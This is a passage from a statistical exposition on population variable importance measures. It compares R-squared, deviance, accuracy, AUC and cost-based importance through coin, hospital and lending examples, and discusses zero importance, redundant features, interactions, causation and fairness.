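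A surplus occurs whenever the outcome is yes/no and two independent features both have some deviance importance. For the surplus to vanish, the features would have to be independent among the cases with Y = 1 and among those with Y = 0, as well as in the whole population. This is possible only if at least one of them has the same distribution in both groups, and then that feature has no importance. The surplus occurs whether the features' effects add up on the probability scale or, as in logistic regression, on the log-odds scale. Deviance importances that sum to more than the total therefore do not show that the features interact.

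### Comparing populations

Dividing by Var(Y) does not change how feature groups rank within a population, because the divisor is the same for every group. Williamson and colleagues chose it partly because it puts all groups on one scale from 0 to 1. It also removes the units. If one hospital records length of stay in hours and another in days, their squared errors differ by a factor of 576, but their R-squared importances are comparable.

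However, the variance can differ between populations, so the same reduction in error can give different percentages. Suppose a marker reduces the best expected squared error for length of stay by one squared day at each of two hospitals. Its importance is 25% at a hospital for routine surgery, where the variance is 4, but 5% at a general hospital, where the variance is 20. Someone who read only the percentages would think the marker much more useful at the first hospital. The larger variance might reflect more varied patients, or only careless records. Random errors in recording the outcome increase Var(Y) but do not change μ or μ₋ₛ, so they lower the importance of every group of features.

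The variance of a yes/no outcome is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. If withholding a group of features moves every prediction by 0.05, the group's importance is 1% at a base rate of 50% and 2.8% at a base rate of 10%. When comparing populations, it is therefore best to report the reduction in squared error and the variance of the outcome as well as their ratio.

Some researchers prefer to divide the gain in R-squared instead by the share of variance that the other features leave unexplained, which gives the partial R-squared. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) defines this measure for linear regressions and for conditional means. The coins' values under each divisor are as follows.

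| Measure | Divisor of the reduction in squared error | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared importance | Variance of the outcome | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Total Sobol index | Variance of the conditional mean | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Partial R-squared | Best expected squared error without the feature | 0.375 | 0.0625 |

All three measures rank the groups of one population in the same order, but they can give conflicting comparisons between two populations. Random errors in recording the outcome do not affect the total Sobol index, which makes it the better choice when two hospitals differ only in the quality of their records. But the index does not show how well the features predict the outcome. A feature can have an index of 0.90 when all the features together explain 1% of the variance.

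The deviance measure divides by the entropy of the outcome, and it can differ greatly from R-squared when the outcome is rare. Suppose a test divides patients into two equal halves, one with a 0.1% risk of a complication and the other with a 0.3% risk, and no other features are available. The test's importance is 0.05% under R-squared and about 1.8% under the deviance measure. Both values are correct for the same test and patients, so a deviance importance from one study is not comparable to an R-squared importance from another.

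## Importance measured by classification accuracy and by AUC

We use R-squared and the deviance measure to evaluate predicted probabilities, but a hospital often has to use those probabilities to classify each patient as likely to return or not, or to rank patients so that staff can start with those at highest risk. We evaluate the classifications with accuracy and the rankings with AUC. Both measures apply to yes/no outcomes, and for both we can obtain the best prediction function from the conditional mean μ.

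### The best classification

The accuracy of a classifier f, which predicts either 1 or 0, is the probability that it is correct:

V(f, P) = P(Y = f(X))

Among cases with features x, the prediction "yes" is correct with probability μ(x) and "no" with probability 1 − μ(x). The best classifier therefore predicts "yes" when μ(x) is above 1/2 and "no" when it is below, and at exactly 1/2 the choice makes no difference. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier. It is correct with probability max(μ, 1 − μ), which equals 1/2 + |μ − 1/2|, so the best achievable accuracy is

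1/2 + E|μ(X) − 1/2|

For the two coins, the four values of μ are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average distance from 1/2 is 0.3, so the best accuracy is 0.80. Without X₂, the best predictions are 0.2 and 0.8. Their average distance from 1/2 is also 0.3, so the best accuracy is still 0.80. Without X₁, the best predictions are 0.4 and 0.6, and the best accuracy drops to 0.60. Under accuracy, X₁ therefore has an importance of 0.20 and X₂ has none.

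X₂ does change the probabilities, but never enough to change a classification. Withholding a group of features affects a case only if μ and μ₋ₛ are on opposite sides of 1/2. The case then gets the less likely label, and its chance of a correct prediction falls by 2|μ − 1/2|. Williamson and colleagues derive this loss for any competing classifier in their proof that the Bayes classifier is optimal. Withholding X₁ switches the label in the half of cases where the coins differ. In each of these, the chance of a correct prediction falls by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the importance of X₁ is half of 0.4, or 0.20.

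### The best ranking

For AUC, f gives each case a score, and V(f, P) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. To find the best score, take two independent cases whose probabilities of a positive outcome are μ and μ′. With probability μ(1 − μ′) only the first is positive, and with probability μ′(1 − μ) only the second is. The difference between these probabilities is μ − μ′, so AUC is highest when the case with the larger μ gets the higher score. Scoring each case by μ does this, as does any strictly increasing function of μ, such as the log-odds.

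The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. The better order is therefore correct with probability

[μ(1 − μ′) + μ′(1 − μ) + |μ − μ′|] / 2

Each of the first two terms averages π(1 − π) over independent pairs, where π is the share of positives. AUC considers only the pairs with one positive and one negative case, which make up 2π(1 − π) of all pairs. Dividing by this share gives

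best AUC = 1/2 + E|μ(X) − μ(X′)| / (4π(1 − π))

where X′ holds the features of an independent second case. The same formula follows from two results of Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, one for the smallest possible share of wrongly ordered pairs and one that converts this share into AUC. They point out that E|μ(X) − μ(X′)| is Gini's mean difference, a classical measure of how widely a quantity varies. It is zero if every case has the same probability. It reaches its maximum of 2π(1 − π) if the features determine the outcome, and the AUC is then 1. (The paper prints this maximum as ½π(1 − π), a slip that would limit AUC to 0.625.)

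For the coins, the mean difference is 0.35 with both features, 0.30 without X₂ and 0.10 without X₁. Since 4π(1 − π) is 1 here, the best AUCs are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, respectively, so the importance is 0.05 for X₂ and 0.25 for X₁.

Williamson and colleagues give a different proof that μ is optimal, using the ROC curve. For every cut-off on the score, the curve plots the share of positive cases above the cut-off against the share of negative cases above it, and AUC is the area under the curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, flagging the cases with the highest μ identifies the most positives for any given share of negatives flagged. The ROC curve of μ is therefore at least as high as any other at every point, so no other score has a larger AUC. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) states the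 same result for every strictly increasing function of μ.

*On Tree-based Methods for Similarity Learning* (2019) counts ties as half in its definition of AUC, whereas the formula in Williamson and colleagues gives them no credit. This makes no difference in their simulations, where the features are continuous and ties practically never occur, but it would make a large difference for the coins. With only X₁ available, the best AUC is 0.80 if ties count as half and 0.64 if they count as zero. Under the second rule, adding a column of random numbers could raise the AUC from 0.64 to 0.80 by breaking the ties, so pure noise would have an importance of 0.16.

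### Importance as a loss of spread

If μ is the same for every case, the features are useless for prediction. R-squared and the deviance measure are then 0, AUC is 1/2, and the best classifier always predicts the more common outcome. Predictiveness comes from the spread of the probabilities μ across cases. Withholding a group of features replaces μ with its average among cases that agree on the remaining features. Averaging pulls the values closer together, and the importance of the group is the resulting loss of spread.

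Under squared error, log-likelihood and accuracy, the best expected score at a probability p is a convex function of p, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Under accuracy, it is the V-shaped function max(p, 1 − p). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls the difference a Jensen gap and uses it to measure how much information the features hold about the outcome. AUC compares pairs of cases, so it needs a slightly different argument. The function |μ − μ′| is convex in the pair (μ, μ′), so averaging cannot increase it. But the same paper proves that the best AUC is not the average of any fixed convex function of p, and Tang and Westling left AUC out of their theory of feature selection for this reason.

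R-squared and AUC turn out to be close relatives. The variance of μ is half the average squared difference between two independent cases, so for a yes/no outcome the best values satisfy

R-squared = E[(μ − μ′)²] / (2π(1 − π))

2 × AUC − 1 = E|μ − μ′| / (2π(1 − π))

The only difference is the square. Large differences between cases dominate R-squared, while small ones count for relatively more in AUC.

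We can compare the other measures by looking at decision thresholds. Suppose someone acts whenever the predicted probability is at least c. A feature helps them only if it moves some cases across c. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* shows that a large class of losses, including squared error and log-likelihood, are weighted mixtures of the losses at all thresholds between 0 and 1. Squared error weights every threshold equally. Log-likelihood uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at c = 0.01 as at c = 0.5. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5. In the coin example, X₁ matters at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, while X₂ matters only between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.9.

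### The two coins on all four measures

| Measure | Best value with both | Without X₁ | Without X₂ | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Deviance measure | 0.325 | 0.029 | 0.278 | 0.296 | 0.047 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

X₁ is more important than X₂ on every measure, but the ratio of their importances is 9 under R-squared, about 6 under the deviance measure and 5 under AUC. Under accuracy, X₂ has zero importance.

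The zero is due to the single threshold. Once X₁ is known, X₂ doesn't affect which outcome is more likely, but it still matters to someone who needs the actual probability, because 0.1 and 0.3 are very different risks.

The ratio is largest under R-squared because that measure squares the change in each prediction. It is smaller under the deviance measure, which gives extra weight to changes near 0 and 1, where X₂ has its effect.

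AUC instead depends on how pairs of cases are ranked. Without X₂, cases with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 tie, as do cases with 0.7 and 0.9, but no pair is in the wrong order. Without X₁, cases with 0.1 and 0.7 tie, as do cases with 0.3 and 0.9, and the cases with 0.3 now rank above those with 0.7. A tie lowers AUC in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, and a reversal lowers it by twice as much. Up to a common factor, the two ties without X₂ lower AUC by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Without X₁, the two ties and the reversal lower it by 0.6 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.0, five times as much.

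The R-squared importances add up to the total gain from both coins, and the deviance importances add up to slightly more. The accuracy and AUC importances add up to less. Under accuracy the sum is 0.20, but the two coins together raise the best accuracy by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. X₂ on its own raises it to 0.60 but adds nothing once X₁ is known. Under AUC the sum is 0.30 and the total gain is 0.35. Because the coins are independent and do not interact on the probability scale, these shortfalls come entirely from the measures.

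Like R-squared and the deviance measure, AUC and accuracy each have their own scale. Both are positive even with no features, which lowers the maximum possible importance. AUC importance cannot exceed 0.5, and accuracy importance cannot exceed the share of the less common outcome.

### A simulation with continuous features

The coins can produce only four probabilities, which makes a zero under accuracy more likely than with continuous features. Williamson and colleagues simulate a probit model in which X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and the probability that Y = 1 is Φ(2.5x₁ + 3.5x₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The true importances are as follows.

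| Measure | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| AUC | 0.105 | 0.221 |

Here the weaker feature, X₁, has clear importance under accuracy. For every value of x₂, some values of x₁ are extreme enough to move the probability across 1/2, so withholding X₁ changes some classifications, most often when x₂ is near zero.

Both measures rank X₂ first, but its importance is about 1.7 times that of X₁ under accuracy and 2.1 times under AUC. Accuracy gives larger importance values than AUC for these features, but smaller ones for the coins. With both features, the best accuracy is about 0.93 and the best AUC is about 0.98. Without X₁, these fall to about 0.79 and 0.88. AUC falls less because many pairs of cases are so far apart that ranking by X₂ alone still orders them correctly, even when classifying by X₂ alone gets one of the two wrong.

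### Rare outcomes

When positive cases are rare, few or no cases may have a probability above 1/2, and accuracy importance is then close to zero. The blood marker from the first example separates patients with a 30% risk of returning from those with a 10% risk. With or without the marker, the best classifier predicts "no" for every patient and is correct for 80% of them. The marker's accuracy importance is therefore zero, while its AUC importance is about 0.16.

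Suppose the share of positives in the coin example falls from 50% to 10%, while the distribution of the coins among positives and among negatives stays the same. AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, so its best values do not change, and the importances of X₁ and X₂ are still 0.25 and 0.05. Under accuracy, both importances fall to zero, because the probability of a positive is only 1/2 even when both coins show 1. Under R-squared, the importance of X₁ falls from 0.36 to 0.21 and that of X₂ rises from 0.04 to 0.06. AUC is therefore convenient for comparing two populations that differ only in how common the outcome is.

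AUC can also make a feature look more useful than it is. The earlier test divides patients into two halves, with a 0.1% and a 0.3% risk of a complication. Its importance is only 0.05% under R-squared, which depends on the squares of these small differences in risk, but about 0.125 under AUC, which depends only on how the patients are ranked. Yet 99.7% of the patients in the higher-risk half will have no complication, so if the preventive treatment is expensive or dangerous, the test may not change what anybody does.

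Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*. They predicted suicide attempts in the 90 days after a mental health visit, using 343,950 visits by 184,782 patients of two US health systems. An attempt followed about 0.5% of visits, so predicting "no" every time would be about 99.5% accurate. They wanted to know the importance of a single item on suicidal thoughts from a depression questionnaire. They measured it by AUC, the usual summary in this field, and by sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) when visits above the 95th percentile of predicted risk are flagged. Sensitivity is the share of attempts that follow flagged visits, and PPV is the share of flagged visits that an attempt follows.

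Adding the item to age, sex and earlier self-harm raised AUC by an estimated 0.092, sensitivity by 0.163 and PPV by 0.013, averaged over up to six visits per patient. The gain in PPV is large for an outcome this rare, because even perfect predictions could only reach a PPV of 0.10 if the flagged visits are the top 5%.

With no other features in the comparison, the item's AUC importance was higher, at 0.129, but its sensitivity importance was only 0.002. The gain in PPV was about the same as before, at 0.014. If exactly 5% of visits are flagged, sensitivity is ten times PPV, so we would expect sensitivity to gain about 0.14. Ties are a likely explanation for the discrepancy. A questionnaire item has only a few possible answers, so many visits get the same predicted risk, and the 95th percentile does not cut off 5% of them. Measures with a fixed cut-off are therefore unreliable for comparing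 very small sets of features.

### Other thresholds and unequal costs

Lowering the threshold for predicting "yes", say to 0.2 for a rare outcome, does not change population importance measured by accuracy. The definition uses the best function f, and if the rule is to predict "yes" when f(x) exceeds 0.2, the best f exceeds 0.2 exactly where μ exceeds 1/2. To move the threshold on μ, we have to change how predictions are scored.

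The natural way to do this is to give the two kinds of error different costs. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a missed positive. Acting on a case costs a(1 − μ) on average, and not acting costs bμ, so it is best to act when

μ ≥ a / (a + b)

When the two kinds of error have equal costs, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for accuracy. If V is the negative of the expected cost, a feature's importance is the average amount saved per case when the best decisions are based on it as well as the other features.

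Suppose the coins are two features of a patient, Y = 1 means a return to hospital, and the hospital can prevent the harm of a return by calling the patient. The loss is 1 for calling a patient who would not have returned and 4 for failing to call one who returns. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

| Features available | Best decision | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Call everyone except patients with both coins at 0 | 0.375 |
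| X₁ only | Call patients with X₁ = 1; for the others, calling and not calling cost the same | 0.50 |
| X₂ only | Call everyone | 0.50 |

Each coin now has an importance of 0.125, including X₂, which had none under accuracy. The hospital can safely leave out only the patients with a risk of 0.1, and it needs both coins to identify them. The population and its probabilities are the same as before, so the change in importance comes only from the costs.

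### Choosing a measure

Williamson recommends choosing a measure relevant to the task. In practice, this means asking what someone will do with the predictions.

If the predictions lead to a single action and the costs of both kinds of error are roughly known, expected cost is the best measure, since it expresses importance in units that the hospital can compare with the price of collecting the feature. Accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally bad. That assumption is reasonable for tasks such as sorting images into two categories, but rarely for medical decisions, where missing a disease is usually worse than an unnecessary check.

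Often the limit is capacity rather than cost. If nurses can call only 5% of patients, the relevant measure is sensitivity among the top 5%, which is the share of patients who will return that are in that group. AUC also rises when patients whom nobody will call are ordered correctly. *Ranking the best instances* proposes a compromise that restricts AUC to the top of the ranking. Ranking by μ also maximizes this restricted AUC, since the ROC curve of μ is the highest everywhere.

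AUC is suitable when the whole order matters, or when different users will apply different cut-offs to the same score. *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (2024) describes ranking as a nested series of classification tasks with different error costs, and a good ranking must do well on all of them. But AUC ignores the size of the probabilities. If a doctor tells patients their risk, or weighs it against side effects that vary from patient to patient, a measure of the probabilities themselves is better. R-squared is a sensible default because it treats all thresholds alike. The deviance measure is preferable when it matters whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

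The most relevant measure may also be hard to estimate. In the suicide study, Williamson and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 people, of whom about 16% had the outcome at each time point. Their 95% confidence intervals for average AUC importance contained the true value in 92% to 99% of the simulated datasets. For sensitivity in the top 5%, the intervals contained the true value in only 55% to 68% of datasets when they added a feature to a small base set and used a flexible combination of learners. With logistic regression, which fit the simulated data well, this rate was close to 95%. The theory behind confidence intervals for accuracy and AUC requires that not too many cases lie very close to the threshold or to each other. A hospital with few positive cases might still use AUC for its main analysis and report sensitivity as a supplement. It should make this choice before seeing the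 results, because a feature that looks unimportant on one measure may look important on another.

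## What zero, small and large values mean

A feature group has zero population importance if it is conditionally independent of the outcome, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, prove this for any loss function, provided that the function class is unrestricted. Positive importance on any measure therefore implies that the group adds information about the outcome. Zero importance does not necessarily imply conditional independence, and what it does imply depends on the measure.

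### Zero under squared error and under log-likelihood

Under squared error, the importance of a group is proportional to the average squared distance between μ and μ₋ₛ. An average of squares is zero only if practically every one of them is zero, so zero importance means that

μ(X) = μ₋ₛ(X) with probability 1

Du and colleagues state this as a lemma and point out that it is weaker than conditional independence. Given the other features, the average outcome does not depend on the group, but other aspects of the outcome's distribution still might.

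For example, suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay, and the only available feature is which of two surgical units they are in. In unit A, everyone stays for 5 days. In unit B, 80% of patients stay for 4 days and 20% have complications and stay for 9. The average is 5 days in both units, so the best prediction under squared error is 5 days for everybody, and the unit has zero importance.

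Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is 5 days in unit A and 4 in unit B. Knowing the unit reduces the expected error from 0.8 to 0.5 days. If the task is to predict the whole distribution of stays, scored by log-likelihood, knowing the unit removes 73% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The risk of a nine-day stay, for example, depends on the unit.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a normally distributed outcome, where one feature sets the mean and the other sets only the variance. (The paper allows the second feature to be negative, which a variance cannot be, but any positive feature would work.) *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) gives the general rule that zero refers only to the summary of the distribution that the score targets, such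 as the mean or the median. An unchanged mean is a weaker condition than independence but stronger than zero correlation. The blood marker from the first example has zero correlation with readmission, because low and high levels are equally dangerous, but the average outcome still depends on it.

Zero importance implies conditional independence only if the score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution gets the best possible expected score. Log-likelihood is one such score. Raskutti and colleagues prove that zero importance and conditional independence are equivalent under any strictly proper score, as long as the function class contains the true conditional distributions.

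Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that the two conditions are also equivalent if Y is μ(X) plus noise that is independent of all the features, so that a feature can affect the outcome only through its mean. They describe this as a standard assumption, but it fails for the two surgical units and is doubtful for any outcome whose spread grows with its average, as often happens with hospital costs.

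### Zero for yes/no outcomes

For a yes/no outcome, the probability μ(x) determines the whole distribution, including the variance. Zero importance under either R-squared or the deviance measure therefore means that the outcome is independent of the withheld features given the remaining ones.

Importance measured by AUC is zero in the same situations. Suppose that μ differs from μ₋ₛ for some cases. Since μ₋ₛ averages μ over cases with the same remaining features, μ must vary among some of these cases. So there is a probability t such that, for some combinations of the remaining features, μ can be on either side of t. If we draw two random cases with such combinations, either one may have μ above t while the other has μ below it, so a score that uses only the remaining features cannot always rank the case with the larger μ first. Ranking by μ always does, so the best AUC with the group is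 strictly higher than the best AUC without it.

Pepe, in *Testing for Improvement in Prediction Model Performance*, proves a result of this kind for adding a predictor to a risk model. No improvement in the ROC curve, no change in the distribution of risk, and an integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) of zero are each equivalent to a zero coefficient for the new predictor. Kerr (2023) also lists equal AUCs among the equivalent conditions. The IDI, which is popular in medicine, is the increase in the gap between the average predicted risks of positive and negative cases. If the predictions are the best possible, this gap equals R-squared, so the IDI equals the R-squared importance. With both coins from the earlier example, the average predictions are 0.70 for positives and 0.30 for negatives, so the gap is 0.40, as before.

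*Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) describes an analysis of HDL cholesterol in heart disease models, in which the IDI was highly significant but the change in AUC was not. Because these two measures are zero in the same cases, HDL cholesterol cannot add information under one and none under the other. Probably the gain was small and the two tests differ in how easily they detect a small gain.

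Zero importance under accuracy means only that the best yes/no decisions are just as accurate without the withheld features. This happens exactly when, for practically every combination of the remaining features, μ is either at least 1/2 in all cases with that combination or at most 1/2 in all of them. This is why the second coin had no importance under accuracy. Dai and colleagues likewise advise interpreting a test of zero importance according to the loss it uses.

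### What makes a value large

Recall the formula for R-squared importance when the conditional mean is linear. If Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that the other features can predict, we can write it as

ψⱼ = βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ) × (1 − Rⱼ²) / Var(Y)

A feature's importance depends on how strongly the outcome responds to it, how much it varies in the population, and how poorly the other features can replace it. Outside linear models, the same properties matter, but the importance isn't a simple product of them.

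*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) simulates an outcome equal to 2X₁ + X₃ plus a little noise. The four features are normally distributed and independent, except that X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.8. When each feature has a variance of 1, the population values are as follows.

| Feature | Coefficient | Share of its variance that the other features cannot predict | R-squared using this feature alone | Importance |
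|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| X₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of X₁ is twice that of X₃, so X₁ would be four times as important as X₃ if all the features were independent. X₁ is only 1.44 times as important because X₂ can partly replace it. X₂ could explain half the variance of the outcome by itself, but it adds no predictive information beyond what X₁ provides. When Burk and colleagues retrained a random forest without X₂, the error hardly changed.

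A feature's importance depends on how much the feature varies in the population, as well as on how strongly the outcome responds to it. For example, if each additional year of age lengthens a hospital stay by 0.1 days on average, and age is unrelated to the other features, withholding age increases the expected squared error by 4.3 squared days in a population spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 90. In a trial that admits only patients aged 60 to 70, the increase is 0.08 squared days, although a year of age has the same effect. If a hospital gives every surgical patient the same antibiotic, the antibiotic has zero importance for predicting infections there, even if it prevents many of them.

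A feature's importance also depends on how well the other features already predict the outcome, especially under AUC. Suppose a new marker is normally distributed among positives and among negatives, with the same spread in both groups, and each standard deviation increase multiplies the odds of disease by 1.65. Suppose also that the existing features form a score with the same kind of distribution, and that the marker is independent of this score within each group.

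| Best AUC without the marker | Best AUC with the marker | Importance of the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.008 |

The odds ratio is the same in each row, but the room for improvement shrinks from row to row. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* cites simulations by Pepe and colleagues that also show that a single marker raises the AUC meaningfully only if its association with the outcome is of a size epidemiologists seldom observe.

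Williamson and colleagues say that whether a loss is large enough to matter depends on the context. They also suggest choosing a threshold β and treating any importance up to β as negligible, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial importance statistically significant. A sensible threshold depends on the expense and effort of measuring the feature. A gain of 0.008 in AUC may justify adding a question to a form but is unlikely to justify a scan.

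### Copies and near-copies

If two features are copies of each other, each has zero importance, however large its coefficient. Du and colleagues show this with the outcome Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are copies of the same variable U. Withholding both features, however, raises the mean squared error by (β₁ + β₂)² Var(U), which may be nearly all of the outcome's variance.

Sometimes one feature can replace another, but not vice versa. In another of the paper's examples, X₂ is symmetric around zero and X₁ is its square. X₁ adds nothing once X₂ is known, but it can't replace X₂ because squaring removes the sign. X₂ is therefore important whenever β₂ is not zero.

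Near-copies are more common in practice, and their importance is small but not exactly zero. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X₃ and X₅ are independent, X₄ is X₃ plus a little noise, and the outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise. The R-squared importance is 0 for X₃, 0.7% for X₄ and 66% for X₅. Together, X₃ and X₄ have an importance of 67%, slightly more than X₅, but both would look useless on a bar chart of single features. Ewald and colleagues list X₅ as the only feature that adds anything to the rest, but X₄ also adds a little, because X₃ does not contain the noise in X₄.

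Discarding every feature with zero importance at once is therefore a mistake. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and conclude that the features with some conditional dependence are then the smallest set that contains all the information about the outcome. Their assumption is not quite strong enough. Suppose that two laboratory values always have the same sign but unrelated magnitudes, and that the outcome is "yes" when the sign is positive. Neither value is a function of the other, but either one predicts the outcome perfectly, so both have zero importance. The conclusion does hold under the stronger assumption that the features have a joint density that is positive everywhere, so no feature can limit the possible values of another. When that is doubtful, the safe procedure is to remove one feature at a time and recalculate the importances,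 or to calculate the importance of the whole group before discarding it.

Whether a zero for redundant features is a defect depends on the purpose. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' example of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, while the neighbourhood provides information that neither contains. It makes sense to discount the overlap when deciding which of these to collect. Du and colleagues agree that this is the right approach for selecting, acquiring or compressing features. Someone who wants to know which features carry the predictive information, shared or not, needs a different measure, such as one that divides the shared part among the features that share it.

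### Features that matter only together

Combinations can instead make single features look more valuable than they are by themselves. In the earlier example where Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coins (1 exactly when they differ), each coin has an R-squared importance of 1, so the importances sum to 2 even though R-squared can't exceed 1. The deviance importances are also 1 each, and under accuracy and AUC each coin has an importance of 0.5, the same as the pair. With ten coins and an outcome that records whether the number of heads is odd, each coin still has an R-squared importance of 1, and the sum is 10.

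Ordinary interactions behave similarly to the exclusive-or, which is an extreme case. Suppose that two drugs are safe separately but always cause bleeding when a patient takes both. If half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other, each drug has an R-squared importance of 2/3, and the sum is 4/3.

As with the deviance measure, though, importances that sum to more than the total do not prove that features interact. If Y is the sum of two standard normal features with a correlation of −0.5, each feature has an R-squared importance of 0.75. These sum to 1.5, above the total of 1, even though the features' effects on Y are additive. This happens because the features tend to offset each other, so either one alone predicts Y poorly.

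Interactions also make it risky to screen features one at a time. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of all the others, and independent of the outcome given them, then it also does not predict the outcome by itself. The reverse is false. In the exclusive-or example, a researcher who keeps only features that predict the outcome by themselves would discard both coins.

### Causes and symptoms

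A cause can have zero importance if the features include a later step in the causal chain. Suppose that X₁ is salt intake, X₂ is blood pressure and Y is damage to the arteries, and that salt causes damage only by raising blood pressure:

X₁ → X₂ → Y

Suppose salt intake X₁ has variance 1, blood pressure X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise with variance 1, and damage Y is X₂ plus more independent noise with variance 1. Eating one more unit of salt increases the damage by one unit on average. Yet salt intake has zero importance, because it adds no information about the damage once blood pressure is known. The R-squared importance of blood pressure is 1/3. If nobody measured blood pressure, the importance of salt intake would rise from zero to 1/3.

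Raskutti and colleagues use a chain without noise, in which X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. X₂ then has zero importance too, so the example combines the causal problem with redundancy. The causal problem also occurs in the noisy chain, where the features are not copies.

A symptom, in contrast, can be very important without causing anything. Suppose a cause C has a variance of 1, the severity of a disease is C plus noise with a variance of 1, and a symptom is the severity plus noise with a variance of 0.25. For predicting severity, the symptom has an R-squared importance of 0.40 and the cause only 0.011, because the symptom follows severity closely, including the part that C does not explain. But reducing C would make the disease milder, while suppressing the symptom would not. Burk and colleagues warn that importance does not imply a causal effect.

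Random assignment makes a causal interpretation possible. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if researchers assign a feature's values at random, the feature is independent of the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on the outcome's distribution. In a randomized trial, if all the other features were measured before treatment, zero R-squared importance means that the treatment does not change the average outcome among patients with the same values of those features. If those features included blood pressure after treatment, a drug that works entirely by lowering blood pressure would have zero importance.

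### Protected attributes and fairness

Laws and policies often forbid decisions based on a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Suppose a lender wants to predict who will default on a loan, and ethnicity has zero R-squared importance. Because default is a yes/no outcome, people with the same other features default at the same rate whatever their ethnicity. The lender can leave ethnicity out without making the best predictions worse, and these predictions match the true default rates within each ethnic group. If the importance were positive, the best predictions without ethnicity would be too high for some ethnic groups and too low for others, even among people with the same other features.

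The lender's decisions can affect ethnic groups unequally even when ethnicity has zero importance. Suppose the default rate is 10% in the north of a city and 30% in the south, regardless of ethnicity, and that 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live in the south. Ethnicity has zero importance once the lender knows the neighbourhood. If the lender rejects everyone with a risk above 20%, it rejects 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among people who would have repaid, it rejects about 88% of the first group and 8% of the second.

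These decisions violate two common fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute, and equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same actual outcome. Raskutti and colleagues express these and several other criteria as statements that the attribute is irrelevant in a particular sense. Demographic parity and equalized odds concern how the attribute relates to the predictions, whereas population importance concerns how much the attribute improves prediction of the outcome beyond the other features.

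Under a third criterion, counterfactual fairness, a prediction is fair if it would stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. If housing discrimination determines where people can live, ethnicity affects the prediction through the neighbourhood, as salt affects arterial damage through blood pressure, but ethnicity's importance is still zero.

An auditor can look for proxies, such as the neighbourhood, by treating the protected attribute as the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues describe a proxy as a feature that helps predict the attribute even when all other features are known. The auditor should also test groups of features, since two near-identical proxies, such as a postcode and a school district, may each have importance close to zero.

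Zero importance also does not show that the lender's actual model ignores ethnicity, because a trained model may use ethnicity as a rough substitute for the neighbourhood. Positive importance is not evidence of discrimination. For example, sex has a large importance for predicting breast cancer for biological reasons. All of these values depend on how the outcome was recorded. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offence, group membership can be important for predicting arrests even if it has no importance for predicting offences.

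## Dividing shared information among correlated features

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two correlated features and some noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

The features are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The noise also has a variance of 1 and is independent of both features.

The sum X₁ + X₂ has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the variance of Y is 4.8, and R-squared with both features is 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79. With only X₂, the best prediction of X₁ is 0.9X₂, so the best prediction of Y is 1.9X₂. Its variance is 1.9² = 3.61, which gives an R-squared of about 0.75. Withholding X₁ therefore lowers R-squared by only 0.19/4.8, or about 0.04, and the same is true of X₂. Withholding both lowers it by about 0.79.

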